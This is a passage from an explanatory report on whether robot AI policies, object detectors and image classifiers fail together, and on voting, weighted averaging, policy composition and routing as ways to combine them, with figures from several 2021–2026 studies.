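Robot policies with different names can contain the same components. The table lists five well-known policies released in 2024 and 2025, as their developers describe them. An image encoder, such as Google's SigLIP or Meta's DINOv2, turns camera pictures into numbers for the rest of the model. Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of robot recordings from many laboratories.

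| Policy and developer | Vision-language model it starts from | Image encoder | Robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, from Stanford and partners | Prismatic, built on Meta's Llama 2 | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Open X-Embodiment |
| π0, from Physical Intelligence | Google's PaliGemma | SigLIP | Own recordings and public sets, including Open X-Embodiment |
| GR00T N1, from NVIDIA | NVIDIA's Eagle-2, built on Hugging Face's SmolLM2 | SigLIP 2 | Own recordings, human video, synthetic data and public sets, including part of Open X-Embodiment |
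| SmolVLA, from Hugging Face | Hugging Face's SmolVLM2, built on SmolLM2 | SigLIP | Public recordings from users of low-cost arms |
| Gemini Robotics, from Google DeepMind | Google's Gemini 2.0 | Not published | Mainly own recordings |

If the warehouse bought robots running the first four policies, it would have four providers, but all the robots would use a version of the SigLIP image encoder. Three of the policies were trained partly on Open X-Embodiment, and NVIDIA's and Hugging Face's also share a language model.

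Models that share parts may still fail differently, because each developer trained its policy further, and that training can change which details of a picture the policy uses. OpenVLA also has a second encoder, which might detect a tub that SigLIP misses. Developers sometimes replace components between versions, so the table may not describe later GR00T or π models. But it shows why a buyer who wants diverse vision needs to ask about the encoder as well as the company.

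### Several policies on the same trials

Testing whether two policies fail together requires running both from the same starting position and recording both outcomes. Their separate success rates are not enough to determine this. If each policy succeeds on 70% of trials, both could fail on anywhere from 0% to 30% of trials, and they would both fail on 9% if their failures were independent.

In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four policies 15,000 times on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. From the undisturbed runs they formed 3,600 pairs in which two policies faced the same configuration, or about 600 for each of the six pairings if they are evenly spread. Counting the pairs in which both policies failed would give the joint failure rate, which could be compared with the product of the two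 policies' separate failure rates.

Lin and colleagues compared the paths the gripper took under different policies. When both policies succeeded, their paths were typically 1.2 cm apart after correction for timing. When only one succeeded, the distance was 3.8 cm. The paths were closer when both succeeded for every task and every pair of policies, although the size of the gap depended heavily on how the researchers represented the paths. Successful runs were also about as far from the human demonstrations as the demonstrations were from one another. Either the policies had learned to imitate the same demonstrations, or the tasks allow only a few good paths, and the data don't show which. Jo and colleagues had much the same difficulty with exam questions.

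There is less data from physical robots. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a network of evaluators who compared seven general-purpose policies in more than 600 pairwise episodes on real robots. Spread evenly across the 21 possible pairings, that would be about 30 episodes each, too few to measure a joint failure rate precisely. The ranking also uses evaluators' preferences, which don't establish whether both runs failed, so counting joint failures would require the success record of each run.

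Another real-robot comparison, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), sorted failures by type on one model of robot arm. Policies of every kind got stuck repeating a movement or lost their grip, but they differed widely in how well they recovered. An imitation-learning baseline, trained to copy demonstrations, more often acted on a wrong estimate of the task's state. Policies with similar success rates could fail in quite different ways. This fits the idea that architecture affects mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two policies fail on the same attempts.

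The case for combining policies therefore still depends mostly on argument. *SWAP* (2026), a paper on choosing between policies during a task, argues that policies trained with different data, architectures or objectives may have complementary strengths and failures. That is plausible, but the language-model results do not guarantee it.

### What makes errors differ

The clearest improvement comes from replacing copies of a model with a different model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies added little. Ten software agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.679. A simulated market of ten such agents was right on 67.6% of questions, slightly less often than a single agent.

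After that, provider and architecture are useful mainly as clues to how a model was made. In the Hugging Face figures, a shared company is associated with 6.6 points more agreement and a shared architecture with 7.6, so each accounts for only a small part of the 42% agreement. Two companies can train similar networks on similar text, and the models a single company sells can have little in common.

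Training data is probably the most important factor for robots, but none of these studies isolates it. Spiro suggests that overlapping internet text, similar feedback training and similar architectures could each explain why models resemble one another, but does not separate their effects. The paper on prediction markets attributes the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Policies that learn mainly from demonstrations may be less affected by preference optimisation, though they can inherit its effects from the language model they start from.

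Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from how models write, without using labels. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a program compressed two models' replies when it could use patterns common to both, correcting for how often each character appears. Pairs with the fewest common patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in the meaning of the replies did not show this relationship. The link is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, and the margin of error included zero on six of the ten benchmarks when each was taken alone. None of the studies in this group has tried the method on robot actions.

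Changing the sensor has the strongest theoretical case but the least evidence here, because language models have no sensors and the robot comparisons did not test different sensors against each other. Littlewood and Miller's calculation supports the change because a scale and a camera have trouble with different objects. At least for clear plastic, a maker limited to one change would do better to add a scale under the shelf than another camera model that starts from SigLIP. The scale would not help with an error of judgement, such as choosing to hand someone a knife, but a differently trained planner might.

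### From exam questions to physical tasks

How often every model gets the same question wrong can depend on the question format. Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form and found none that every model got wrong. When models had to answer 79 of those questions without options, they all got the same 10 wrong, or 12.7%. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. A robot policy has no short list of grips to guess from, so results from free-form answers are probably a better guide for robots.

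The findings apply best to planners, which are often general-purpose language models like those in these studies. A planner's choice of the next box or step is also an answer that a program can compare with another planner's. It seems reasonable to expect planners from different providers to share many errors and sometimes to choose the same wrong box. The 60% figure should not go into a safety calculation, though, because it depends on Helm's questions, the three wrong options for each, and the models available at the time.

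They carry over less well to policies that output movements. Two movements a centimetre apart can both succeed, while two a millimetre apart can have different outcomes if they fall on either side of a tub's edge. A policy also gets fresh camera images as it works, so it may recover from a poor first attempt, which a model answering an exam question once cannot do. On the SO-101 arm, the architectures differed most in recovery. This gives some reason to hope that different policies will overlap less in the tasks they finally fail than in their first mistakes.

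Other differences may make models' mistakes more alike on a robot than on an exam. Exam questions reach every model as clean copies, but models on one robot all receive images affected by the same glare, smudged lens and view blocked by the arm. This shared difficulty could easily outweigh any diversity gained from a second provider.

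## What does voting among several perception models gain?

Voting among perception models usually improves results a little when the models are about equally accurate and differently designed. When one model is clearly better than the others, voting often does not help or makes the results worse.

Perception is still the part of a robot where voting is easiest. An image classifier outputs a label, and an object detector outputs a label and a box for each object it finds. A program can check whether two labels match and whether two boxes overlap. Movements are much harder to compare, because two different reaches can both pick up the same object.

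### Matching boxes and counting votes

Each detector processes the same image and outputs a list of boxes. A program then groups boxes that have the same label and overlap enough to mark one object. Finally, it passes on only the objects that enough detectors reported.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, by Shunsuke Nagao and Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba, uses a threshold of 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach it when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. That is loose for a gripper, which could come down on the rim of a tub even though the boxes match. The vote can also split if one detector labels the tub "bowl" and another labels it "tray", because the program puts the boxes in separate groups and neither gets a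 second vote.

Nagao and Machida compare three rules from earlier work on combining detectors. The affirmative rule keeps any object that at least one detector reported. The consensus rule keeps objects that at least half of the detectors reported, and the unanimous rule keeps only those that all reported.

Suppose three detectors process an image of a shelf that holds a carton, a crate and a clear tub. One detector also reports a box where there is only a reflection.

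| Item | Detectors reporting it | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| Crate | 2 | kept | kept | missed |
| Clear tub | 1 | kept | missed | missed |
| Reflection | 1 | false alarm | dropped | dropped |
| Correct decisions | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The affirmative rule misses the fewest objects and raises the most false alarms, and the unanimous rule does the reverse. Which error is worse depends on what the robot does with the output. If a false alarm about a person in the cell only causes a short pause, the affirmative rule makes sense. Agreement among the detectors matters more before the gripper closes on something. The same detectors can serve both purposes, because both rules use the same lists of boxes.

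### The best and worst that a vote could do

Nagao and Machida use two measures that don't depend on the voting rule. Coverage is the share of items on which at least one detector is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are right. An item can be a real object or a false report, and a detector is right about a false report if it did not make that report. On the example shelf, coverage is 100%, because for each item at least one detector is right. Certainty is 25%, because all three are right only about the carton.

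Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, or one minus the all-wrong rate. As before, it sets an upper limit on how well a vote can do. Certainty, the share that all the detectors get right, sets the lower limit, because a vote keeps those answers. The three rules in the table score between these limits, at 75%, 75% and 50%.

None of them reaches 100%, because the tub and the reflection each get one vote, so a rule that only counts votes must keep both or drop both. To do better, the program would need other evidence that one detector is more reliable than the others, such as its record with clear plastic.

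Coverage can also overstate the value of a bad detector. If a new detector reports objects that aren't there, and no other detector reports them, all the others are right about those items, so coverage can rise even though the new detector has found no additional real objects.

### One to five detectors in a simulated car

Nagao and Machida tested this on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that generates the correct bounding boxes automatically. They placed five cameras on a simulated car in one of CARLA's towns and collected 2,000 images from each. In the main test, up to five detectors processed the images from the central camera. The detectors were YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD, added in that order.

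The last three rows of the table give mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false reports.

| Number of detectors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| Precision, affirmative rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
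| Precision, consensus rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| Precision, unanimous rule | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

The best vote, by consensus among four detectors, scored 0.609. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, so adding three detectors raised the score by about 0.02. The score may also have peaked at four detectors partly because of how the voting rule rounds. The rule requires two votes among three or four detectors, but three among five. Nagao and Machida did not test a strict majority of three out of four, which might have scored lower.

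The consensus vote among three detectors, including RetinaNet, scored 0.560, less than RetinaNet alone. Adding SSD as the fifth detector lowered the score under every rule; it was the weakest of the five, scoring 0.427 alone.

The 0.609 is a mean average precision and the 0.950 is a coverage score, so the gap between them doesn't measure unused potential. Mean average precision also depends on how a detector ranks its detections by confidence. A single YOLOv8n, for example, gets 0.806 on coverage and 0.522 on mean average precision. The study does not score the votes on coverage, so it doesn't show how close any voting rule came to the 0.950 ceiling.

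Nagao and Machida then added two more YOLO detectors and tried all 21 pairs and 35 trios of the seven. Dissimilar detectors covered more of each other's errors. Pairs of YOLO detectors had a coverage of about 0.85, compared with 0.93 for FCOS paired with SSD. All three YOLO detectors together reached 0.87, while RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD together reached 0.95.

High coverage did not guarantee a good voting score, though. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, but their best score under any rule was 0.551, and FCOS alone scored 0.570. Under the consensus rule, none of the 35 trios matched RetinaNet's 0.588. The best trio, RT-DETR, RetinaNet and FCOS, scored 0.571. Under the affirmative rule, only one trio beat RetinaNet, by about 0.005. On these images, a maker would have gained almost nothing by running three detectors instead of the best one.

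Nagao and Machida suggest that when a maker adds a third detector, it should have low certainty with both existing ones, meaning that it is seldom right on exactly the same objects. RT-DETR met this condition when they added it to FCOS and SSD, and it raised coverage the most. But certainty is also low when the new detector is simply poor, so the advice is safe only among detectors of similar quality.

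In a separate test, YOLOv8n processed images from one to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart. Coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903, while precision fell from 0.522 to 0.387 under the affirmative rule and 0.374 under consensus. Part of that fall probably comes from the scoring, because Nagao and Machida graded every camera against the objects visible from the central one. A nearby car appears in a different place in the image from a camera 60 centimetres to the side. A robot with several cameras would have to convert each box to a position in the room before counting votes fairly.

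### Giving better models more votes

One way to handle weaker models is to give their votes less weight. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tried this in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* with three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same photographs of German road signs. They split the 12,630 test images in half, set the weights using one half and measured the results on the other.

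Each model's weight depends on how dangerous its mistakes are as well as how often it makes them. A severe error, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, adds ten penalty points, a minor error adds one, and confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing adds none. A model's weight is inversely proportional to its average penalty. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

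| System | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 |
| Plain majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Average of the three models' probabilities | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted average of the probabilities | 98.40% | 11 |

The plain majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. When all three models disagreed, the system put the vote at a disadvantage by using the output of AlexNet, the weakest of them. A robot could stop instead.

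Gao and colleagues also tried a weighted vote on the labels alone, but EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so the other two models can never outvote it. When they repeated the test on a fresh split of the images, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 alone had the same accuracy and the same number of errors of each kind.

Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. Each model outputs a probability for every possible sign, and the system adds up the weighted probabilities for each sign. Two weaker models with high confidence in the same sign can then outweigh a stronger model with low confidence.

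The gain is small in absolute terms, at about 17 more correct images out of 6,315, six of them severe errors avoided. On the fresh split, the number of severe errors fell only from 16 to 14. On a second collection, of Arabic signs, VGG16 alone was right on 99.56% of images, and the weighted average reached 99.65%. The improvement is consistent and requires nothing beyond running the models, but a buyer shouldn't expect it to be large.

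Gao and colleagues also tested images of signs that they had altered slightly to mislead the models. Under the stronger of two attacks, at its milder setting, all three models lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy. The weighted average was right on 62% of the images and the best single model on 57%. The weighted average made 48 severe errors, the most dangerous kind, compared with 118 for EfficientNetB0 alone and 338 for a plain majority vote.

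### Different designs and different training data

*Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (Filipiuk and Singh, 2022) proposes pairing two kinds of network that process images differently. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image and builds up from local detail. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start. Filipiuk and Singh took two networks of each kind and two of a third design, the MLP-Mixer, and averaged the outputs of every possible pair. All six networks had learned from the same two collections of photographs.

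On ordinary images, the best pair was a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The smaller convolutional network did better when paired with a vision transformer than with the larger convolutional network, even though the larger network was more accurate than the transformer. The transformers did best alone on heavily blurred images, and the convolutional networks did best alone on images with reduced contrast. A robot that meets both conditions has some reason to carry both designs.

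This study counted an output as correct if the right label was among the model's top ten guesses, which is far more lenient than a robot's task allows. The MLP-Mixers also had high diversity scores, mostly because they made many more mistakes. Filipiuk and Singh warn that diversity scores can be misleading when one model is much worse than the other. Choosing detectors by low certainty has the same weakness. Filipiuk and Singh left object detection to later work.

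The policies compared earlier don't offer this kind of diversity. SigLIP and DINOv2, the image encoders they use, are both vision transformers.

Small differences in design do little to stop models from failing together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten letters. They varied the training images, the number of layers and the random starting values. When both networks had the same training images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71, whether or not their layers or starting values differed. With separate training images, it fell to about 0.58. In a second test, on small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.74 with the same images and 0.65 with separate ones.

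When two networks' errors have a correlation of 0.58, the second network catches relatively few of the first one's mistakes. Each network misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, they would both have misread the same letter about 1% of the time, but at this correlation they did so roughly 6.5% of the time.

This is some of the clearest evidence that training data matters more than minor changes in architecture, although it comes from toy problems. It doesn't contradict the results for detectors and transformers, because adding one layer is a much smaller change than switching to another kind of network.

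Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Training on separate data did less harm, lowering accuracy on the letters from about 91% to under 90%.

### One camera, or several kinds of sensor

All the detectors in the main CARLA test shared one camera, so no vote among them could recover an object the camera had missed. The alternative is to give each channel a different kind of sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three usual kinds fail. Cameras are sensitive to glare, bad weather and sudden changes of light. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, works less well in fog and rain and on surfaces that absorb light. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but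 its signals can bounce off several surfaces and produce ghost objects.

Since these weaknesses differ, one sensor can often make up for another during a single disturbance such as sun glare. Possenti and colleagues also list poor calibration, faulty software and combinations of faults. Using several kinds of sensor may help less against these. If someone knocks the mount that holds the camera and the LiDAR, both may report the wrong position.

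A second sensor also has to suit the objects the robot handles. In the warehouse, LiDAR would be a poor complement to a camera because much of the laser light also passes through clear plastic. A scale under the shelf or an ultrasonic sensor, which detects reflected sound, would work better.

Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks up to five views of the same three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced the correlation between errors more than changing the networks did, but did not make the errors independent. The views came from one kind of data, and the researchers say the results do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar, which differ physically.

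Voting between sensors is harder than voting between detectors, because the outputs must first be converted to a common quantity. A scale, for example, outputs a weight, which can't be matched against a detector's bounding box. The experimental golf cart in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* compared distances measured by a stereo camera and a LiDAR. With only two measurements, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which measurement is at fault. The designers therefore trusted the LiDAR and used the camera's distance as a check. For a robot that can stop safely, a simpler option is to act on the shorter distance.

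The golf cart also shows that one sensor may not make up for another's weaknesses as planned. Its LiDAR was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but in a laboratory test it sometimes missed them or measured their distance inaccurately.

Retraining a model can make it fail in cases where it used to cover for another model. In another experiment from the same project, more training raised a network's accuracy at recognising computer attacks from 97.7% to 99%, but the network now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had classified correctly before. A camera network could likewise improve on average but start to fail in cases where it had covered for the LiDAR.

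### From a simulated town to a warehouse

The CARLA results come from one simulated town, and Nagao and Machida acknowledge that they haven't checked them on other data. The golf cart's detector had trouble detecting vehicles in the laboratory, a problem that had not appeared in the fully virtual tests. When shown a white panel with a car printed on it, it often labelled the whole panel "bed", and it labelled some of the test equipment "fridge". Vehicle detection was so poor that the experiments with this detector were almost impossible.

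Homes differ from the simulated road even more than that laboratory did. A household robot works at close range among many kinds of objects, its arm blocks part of the view, and glass and clear plastic are common. Factories are easier in some respects, because the lighting is steady and the engineers know which parts will arrive. They can photograph those parts and train one good detector on them, which may help more than a vote among general-purpose detectors.

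On robots too, combining different designs seems likely to cover more errors than combining similar ones, since this held for both detectors and image classifiers. Weak models in the group also seem likely to cause trouble, which Chen found with language models as well. The specific figures, such as the 0.02 gain from four detectors, should not be assumed to apply in a kitchen or a warehouse.

Box voting also doesn't work directly on a robot whose VLA goes straight from camera images to actions, because there is no list of detected objects to compare. The robot's maker could run several detectors beside the policy and stop the arm when it heads for an object they agree on, but the vote would only cover what is on the shelf, not how the arm should move.

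## How can several robot policies control one robot?

Several policies can control one robot by taking turns or by merging their outputs into one movement. Researchers have tried both on real robot arms, and in both cases the combination succeeded more often than any single policy in it. They wanted to complete more tasks, so they did not count how often all the policies fail on the same attempt.

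A vote seems simpler, but it suits movements less well than labels, because two policies can output different movements and both be right.

### Two good paths with a bad average

Suppose a gripper has to move 40 cm straight ahead along a shelf, and a bottle 20 cm tall stands halfway. In centimetres, x is the distance to the right of the start, y the distance ahead of it and z the height above the shelf. The bottle's centre is at x = 0, y = 20. The gripper hits the bottle if it comes within 5 cm of that point at a height below 20 cm. The table gives the gripper's position when it draws level with the bottle.

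| Output | x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −10 | 20 | 5 | passes on the left |
| Policy B | 10 | 20 | 5 | passes on the right |
| Policy C | 0 | 20 | 30 | passes over the top |
| Average of all three | 0 | 20 | 13 | hits the bottle |
| Middle value of each coordinate | 0 | 20 | 5 | hits the bottle |

Taking the middle of three readings is a common way to ignore one faulty sensor. Here no policy is faulty, but the middle x comes from policy C and the middle height comes from the other two, so the result is a combination that no policy proposed.

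Uneven weights prevent a collision with the bottle only if one policy has at least 75% of the weight. If policy A has weight w and policy B has weight 1 − w, the mixed path crosses y = 20 at x = 10 − 20w. At 70%, the gripper passes 4 cm from the bottle's centre and hits it.

The same thing happens inside a single network that learns from people who chose different routes. In a task from *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right. A network trained to copy the demonstrated actions by minimizing squared error learned their average and pushed the block straight into the obstacle.

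Such clear-cut choices may be uncommon. *ODE Policy* (2026) reports that they occur in only a small part of robot tasks, and that on LIBERO the demonstrated actions for one camera view differ only slightly. Similarly, the successful policies of Lin and colleagues followed paths about a centimetre apart. Averaging would probably do little harm on such tasks, so a maker who tested it only on LIBERO might not discover the problem until the robot faced a clear-cut choice, as in the bottle example. Policies from different companies may also differ more than those of Lin and colleagues, because the companies collected their own demonstrations.

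A safer vote chooses one policy's whole path. The program could group paths that stay within 2 cm of each other and carry out one from the largest group. The paths from policies A, B and C would each form a separate group, so the program would stop the robot even though all three were good. Disagreement between policies is therefore a much weaker sign of error than disagreement between detectors. Policies can also agree on a bad path, for example if all three fail to detect a transparent tub and plan to move through it.

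### Different units, lengths and speeds

Before a program can compare or mix two policies' outputs, it has to convert them to the same form. One policy may output joint angles and another the gripper's position. Some output a position in the room, others a change from the present position. Their chunks of actions may also cover different lengths of time. Sixteen actions at 50 per second cover about a third of a second, while eight actions at 10 per second cover 0.8 seconds, so the program can compare them only over the first third of a second. Two policies that follow the same route at different speeds will also look far apart at any given moment.

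Even small differences of this kind can greatly weaken a combination, including one whose policies all came from the same model. In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, each on one of 18 simulated kitchen tasks, and then merged the copies' weights into one network. The action interface is the part of a policy that converts between physical movements and the numbers inside the network. When each copy could adapt its own interface, the merged networks succeeded on 17.0% of attempts, averaged over four ways of merging. When every copy kept the original interface, they succeeded on 52.8%.

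Policies from separate companies were never built with a common interface. Merging their weights would also remove the protection that different models provide, because it would produce a single network, with no second policy to rely on if that network fails.

### Mixing policies while they generate a movement

*Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents General Policy Composition, a method that combines policies while they are still generating an action. It works with two related kinds of generative model, diffusion and flow matching. Both kinds start with a chunk of random numbers and turn it into a movement over many small steps. At each step, the policy's network takes the unfinished chunk and the robot's observations, and outputs a direction in which to change the numbers so that they look more like the movements in its training data.

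For two policies, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for policy A, which leaves 1 − w for policy B.
2. Draw one random chunk for both policies to work on.
3. Have each policy compute its direction for that chunk, using its own sensors and instruction.
4. Add the directions, w × (direction from A) + (1 − w) × (direction from B), and move the chunk a small step that way.
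5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the noise is gone, then send the chunk to the robot.

The simulated tests used 10 repetitions on some tasks and 100 on others.

Both policies work from the same unfinished chunk, so they can converge on a movement that is likely under both. The probability of each movement is then roughly proportional to the product of the two policies' probabilities for it, each raised to the power of that policy's weight. Suppose policy A passes the bottle on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%, while policy B passes on the left 20% of the time and on the right 80%. With equal weights, the left route scores √(0.6 × 0.2) = 0.35 and the right route √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57, so the combined policy goes left about 38% of the time and right about 62%. A path through the middle scores zero because neither policy takes it.

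Composing policies works only if they have some routes in common. If A's paths are spread in a bell curve around x = −10 and B's in an equally wide one around x = 10, composing them with equal weights gives a bell curve around x = 0, the middle of the bottle. In the simulated tests, Cao and colleagues mostly trained the policies on the same demonstrations, so some overlap was likely, but policies from two different companies might not overlap at all.

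A single policy that has learned both routes can also be unsafe. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves that if a policy turns random numbers smoothly into actions, and some of its actions go left and some go right, a few must fall in the forbidden gap between them. More actions fall in the gap when the policy is smoother or the gap is wider.

### Why the partner matters

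Cao and colleagues prove that some weight makes the mixed direction at least as accurate as the better policy's, measured by average squared error. If neither policy is systematically off in one direction, the best weight for policy A is

w = (v_B − c) / (v_A + v_B − 2c)

where v_A and v_B are the variances of the two policies' errors and c is their covariance, which is large when they tend to make the same errors. If both variances are 1 and the errors are unrelated, equal weights halve the squared error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, equal weights reduce it by only a quarter. Now suppose policy B's errors are twice as large, so that v_B is 4, and the correlation is still 0.5, which makes c equal to 1. The best weight for A is then 3/3, or 100%, and B contributes nothing.

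The proof covers the accuracy of each small step, and greater accuracy there does not guarantee that the robot will avoid the bottle. The proof also doesn't provide a weight to use in practice, because nobody knows the correct direction to measure errors against. Cao and colleagues instead ran the robot with each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose one with a high success rate. The table gives some of their results. Robomimic, PushT and RoboTwin are simulated benchmarks. A point-cloud policy uses measured three-dimensional positions instead of colour images.

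| Test | First policy alone | Second policy alone | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic and PushT, Florence-based policy with Flow Policy | 78.8% | 59.9% | 86.4% |
| Robomimic and PushT, π0 with Flow Policy | 86.4% | 59.9% | 88.9% |
| RoboTwin, colour-image policy with point-cloud policy | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| RoboTwin, the VLA RDT with point-cloud policy | 40% | 65% | 72% |
| Real arm, placing bottles | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
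| Real arm, hanging a mug | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Real arm, cleaning a table | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In simulation, the average gains over the better policy ranged from 2 to about 7.5 points. The largest gain brought a pair of weaker policies level with π0 running alone, so a maker with access to π0 could have got the same result by switching to it.

The real-arm gains are too small to be strong evidence. Testing several weights and reporting the best also tends to overstate the gain. If each of nine weights truly succeeded 55% of the time and was tested 20 times, the best would still average about 14 successes. The simulated results, from 100 or 200 attempts per weight, are more convincing. On RoboTwin's mug-hanging task, the point-cloud policy succeeded 21% of the time alone, and eight mixtures with RDT all did better, the best reaching 36%.

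Combining a strong policy with a weak one can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. On a simulated lifting task, π0 alone succeeded 99% of the time and Flow Policy alone 13%. Together they succeeded 100% of the time when π0 had 80% of the weight, 92.5% when it had half, and only 32.5% when it had 30%. On another task, where the two policies scored 34.5% and 5%, every mixture did worse than the better policy alone. Cao and colleagues recommend giving more than half of the weight to the stronger policy, but a maker has to know which one that is, and it may change from task to task.

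Two other rules recompute the weights at every step. One pushes towards movements that are equally likely under both policies. The other gives more weight to whichever policy makes the unfinished chunk more likely, so it would tend to commit to one side of the bottle. With either rule, two weak policies that scored 39% and 30% alone reached about 64% together, compared with 41% for the fixed mix. Neither rule works directly with flow-matching models such as π0.

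Composition is hardest to use with models from competing companies, which is where a buyer most wants diversity. The program needs each policy's direction at every step, but a closed service normally returns only the finished chunk of actions. Policies such as OpenVLA, which output an action as a sequence of symbols, don't compute this direction. Two policies with different chunk lengths can work together, but only one of them determines the last part of the longer chunk.

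Most of the tested policies were less different than their names suggest, because they had mostly learned from the same demonstrations and the version of π0 in these tests used the same vision-language model, Florence, as the Florence-based policies. The pair of policies with different sensors is more promising. On a simulated cup-placing task, the colour-image policy succeeded 42% of the time, the point-cloud policy 62%, and the two together 86%. But composition always outputs a movement, even when the two policies' directions conflict, so it doesn't warn that one of the sensors may be wrong.

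### Taking turns

Routing needs only the policies' finished action chunks, so in principle it could also use policies from closed services. The router in *SWAP*, by Das, Prajapati and colleagues at the University of Southern California, chooses again each time the robot is ready for a new chunk.

The router uses a separate network, called a critic, to choose a policy. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first turns the camera image and the instruction into 2,048 numbers. The critic takes these numbers and a label for one policy, and estimates how much reward will follow if that policy acts next. It repeats this for every policy. The router then runs the policy with the highest estimate for one chunk of actions, and the process starts again with a new image.

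The critic learned from recordings of each policy working alone, with 10 successes and 10 failures on every task. The only reward was 10 points at the end of a successful attempt. Later rewards count for less, so the critic gives higher scores to policies that finish quickly as well as reliably. Suppose each chunk of delay reduces the reward by 1%. A policy with a 90% chance of finishing in 20 chunks then scores 0.9 × 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 7.4. One with an 80% chance of finishing in 10 chunks scores about 7.2, so the router picks the slower but more reliable policy.

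Das and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm with three short tasks, such as putting a marker in a bowl. Each system made ten attempts at each task.

| System | Successes in 30 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 12 | 40.0% |
| π0.5 | 13 | 43.3% |
| π0-FAST | 19 | 63.3% |
| Random choice at each chunk | 20 | 66.7% |
| Learned router | 29 | 96.7% |

Even random switching was slightly better than the best single policy. After a failed grasp, a policy running alone usually hovered until time ran out, whereas random switching soon replaced it with another. The learned router mostly chose π0-FAST for moving through open space and π0.5 for grasping. In one run, the arm dropped the marker, and the router switched to π0.5 to pick it up again.

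A router that switches policies partway through a task can also exceed the limit set by the all-wrong rate. It can complete an attempt on which every policy would have failed alone, because one policy may get through the part where another fails. If the three policies had failed independently on each task, all three would have failed on about 13% of attempts, so a router that kept one policy for the whole attempt could have succeeded on at most 87%. The attempts with one policy at a time don't show how often all three would actually have failed.

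The router succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with unfamiliar objects on the table, compared with 7 of 20 for the best single policy. The result is encouraging, but every test was a short tabletop task, and the gains depended on the critic having learned which policy was good at what.

### When the router picks the wrong policy

The router did worse in LIBERO-Plus, a simulation with altered scenes, where it could choose among π0 and four versions of OpenVLA. The critic had learned from recordings of the ordinary LIBERO tasks and had to choose among the same policies in the altered scenes without further training.

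| System | Ordinary LIBERO | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 81% | 54.2% |
| OpenVLA-Spatial | 62% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.6% | 69.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 54.8% | 80.8% |
| Random choice at each chunk | not reported | 2.7% |
| Learned router | not reported | 62.65% |
| Learned router without π0 | not reported | 70.65% |

π0 was the best policy in the ordinary scenes, and the critic kept favouring it in the altered ones, where it was fourth of the five. Removing it raised the router's success by 8 points, but that was still 10 points below OpenVLA-OFT+. The critic had learned correctly from its recordings, and the recordings no longer described the conditions. A warehouse could face the same problem after a change of packaging.

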